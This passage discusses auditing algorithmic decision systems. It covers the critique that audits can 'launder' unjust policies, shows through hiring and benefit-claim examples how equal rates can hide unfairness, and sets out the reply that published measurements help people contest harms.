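Some critics argue that an audit can make an unjust policy look respectable. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering", and it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Officials first make a political choice about what to predict. Developers turn that choice into a technical target, auditors check the system against fairness measures, and the public sees a system with an audit's approval.

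The choice of data can have the same effect. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders imagine an employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but an auditor should ask why only two women applied. In another example, a company is known for not hiring women, so only exceptionally strong women apply. Equal hiring rates would then hide that women have to meet a higher standard.

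Galdon Clavell and colleagues would compare applicants with the wider population as well as with one another. This can reveal who is missing, although the employer may not be the cause. For example, few women may have the training for the job. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who chose the objective and ask who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can challenge a decision. They also want affected communities to influence a system's aims before launch. An auditor can report the answers, but only someone with authority over the policy can abandon it.

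Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply to the critics that people can contest a harm more easily once someone has measured it. They cite the Pittsburgh Survey of 1907–1908, which documented working conditions in the city's industries and supported campaigns to compensate injured workers. This argument holds only if the measurements become public, so it does not apply to the families in the unpublished child-welfare audit.

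Published figures can also help people who reject a system's purpose. Suppose an agency processes 80,000 correct benefit claims a year and wrongly flags 5% of them in every group. An auditor might call the system fair because the rates are equal, but opponents can use the same audit to show that the agency wrongly flags 4,000 claims a year, and ask whether the policy is worth it.
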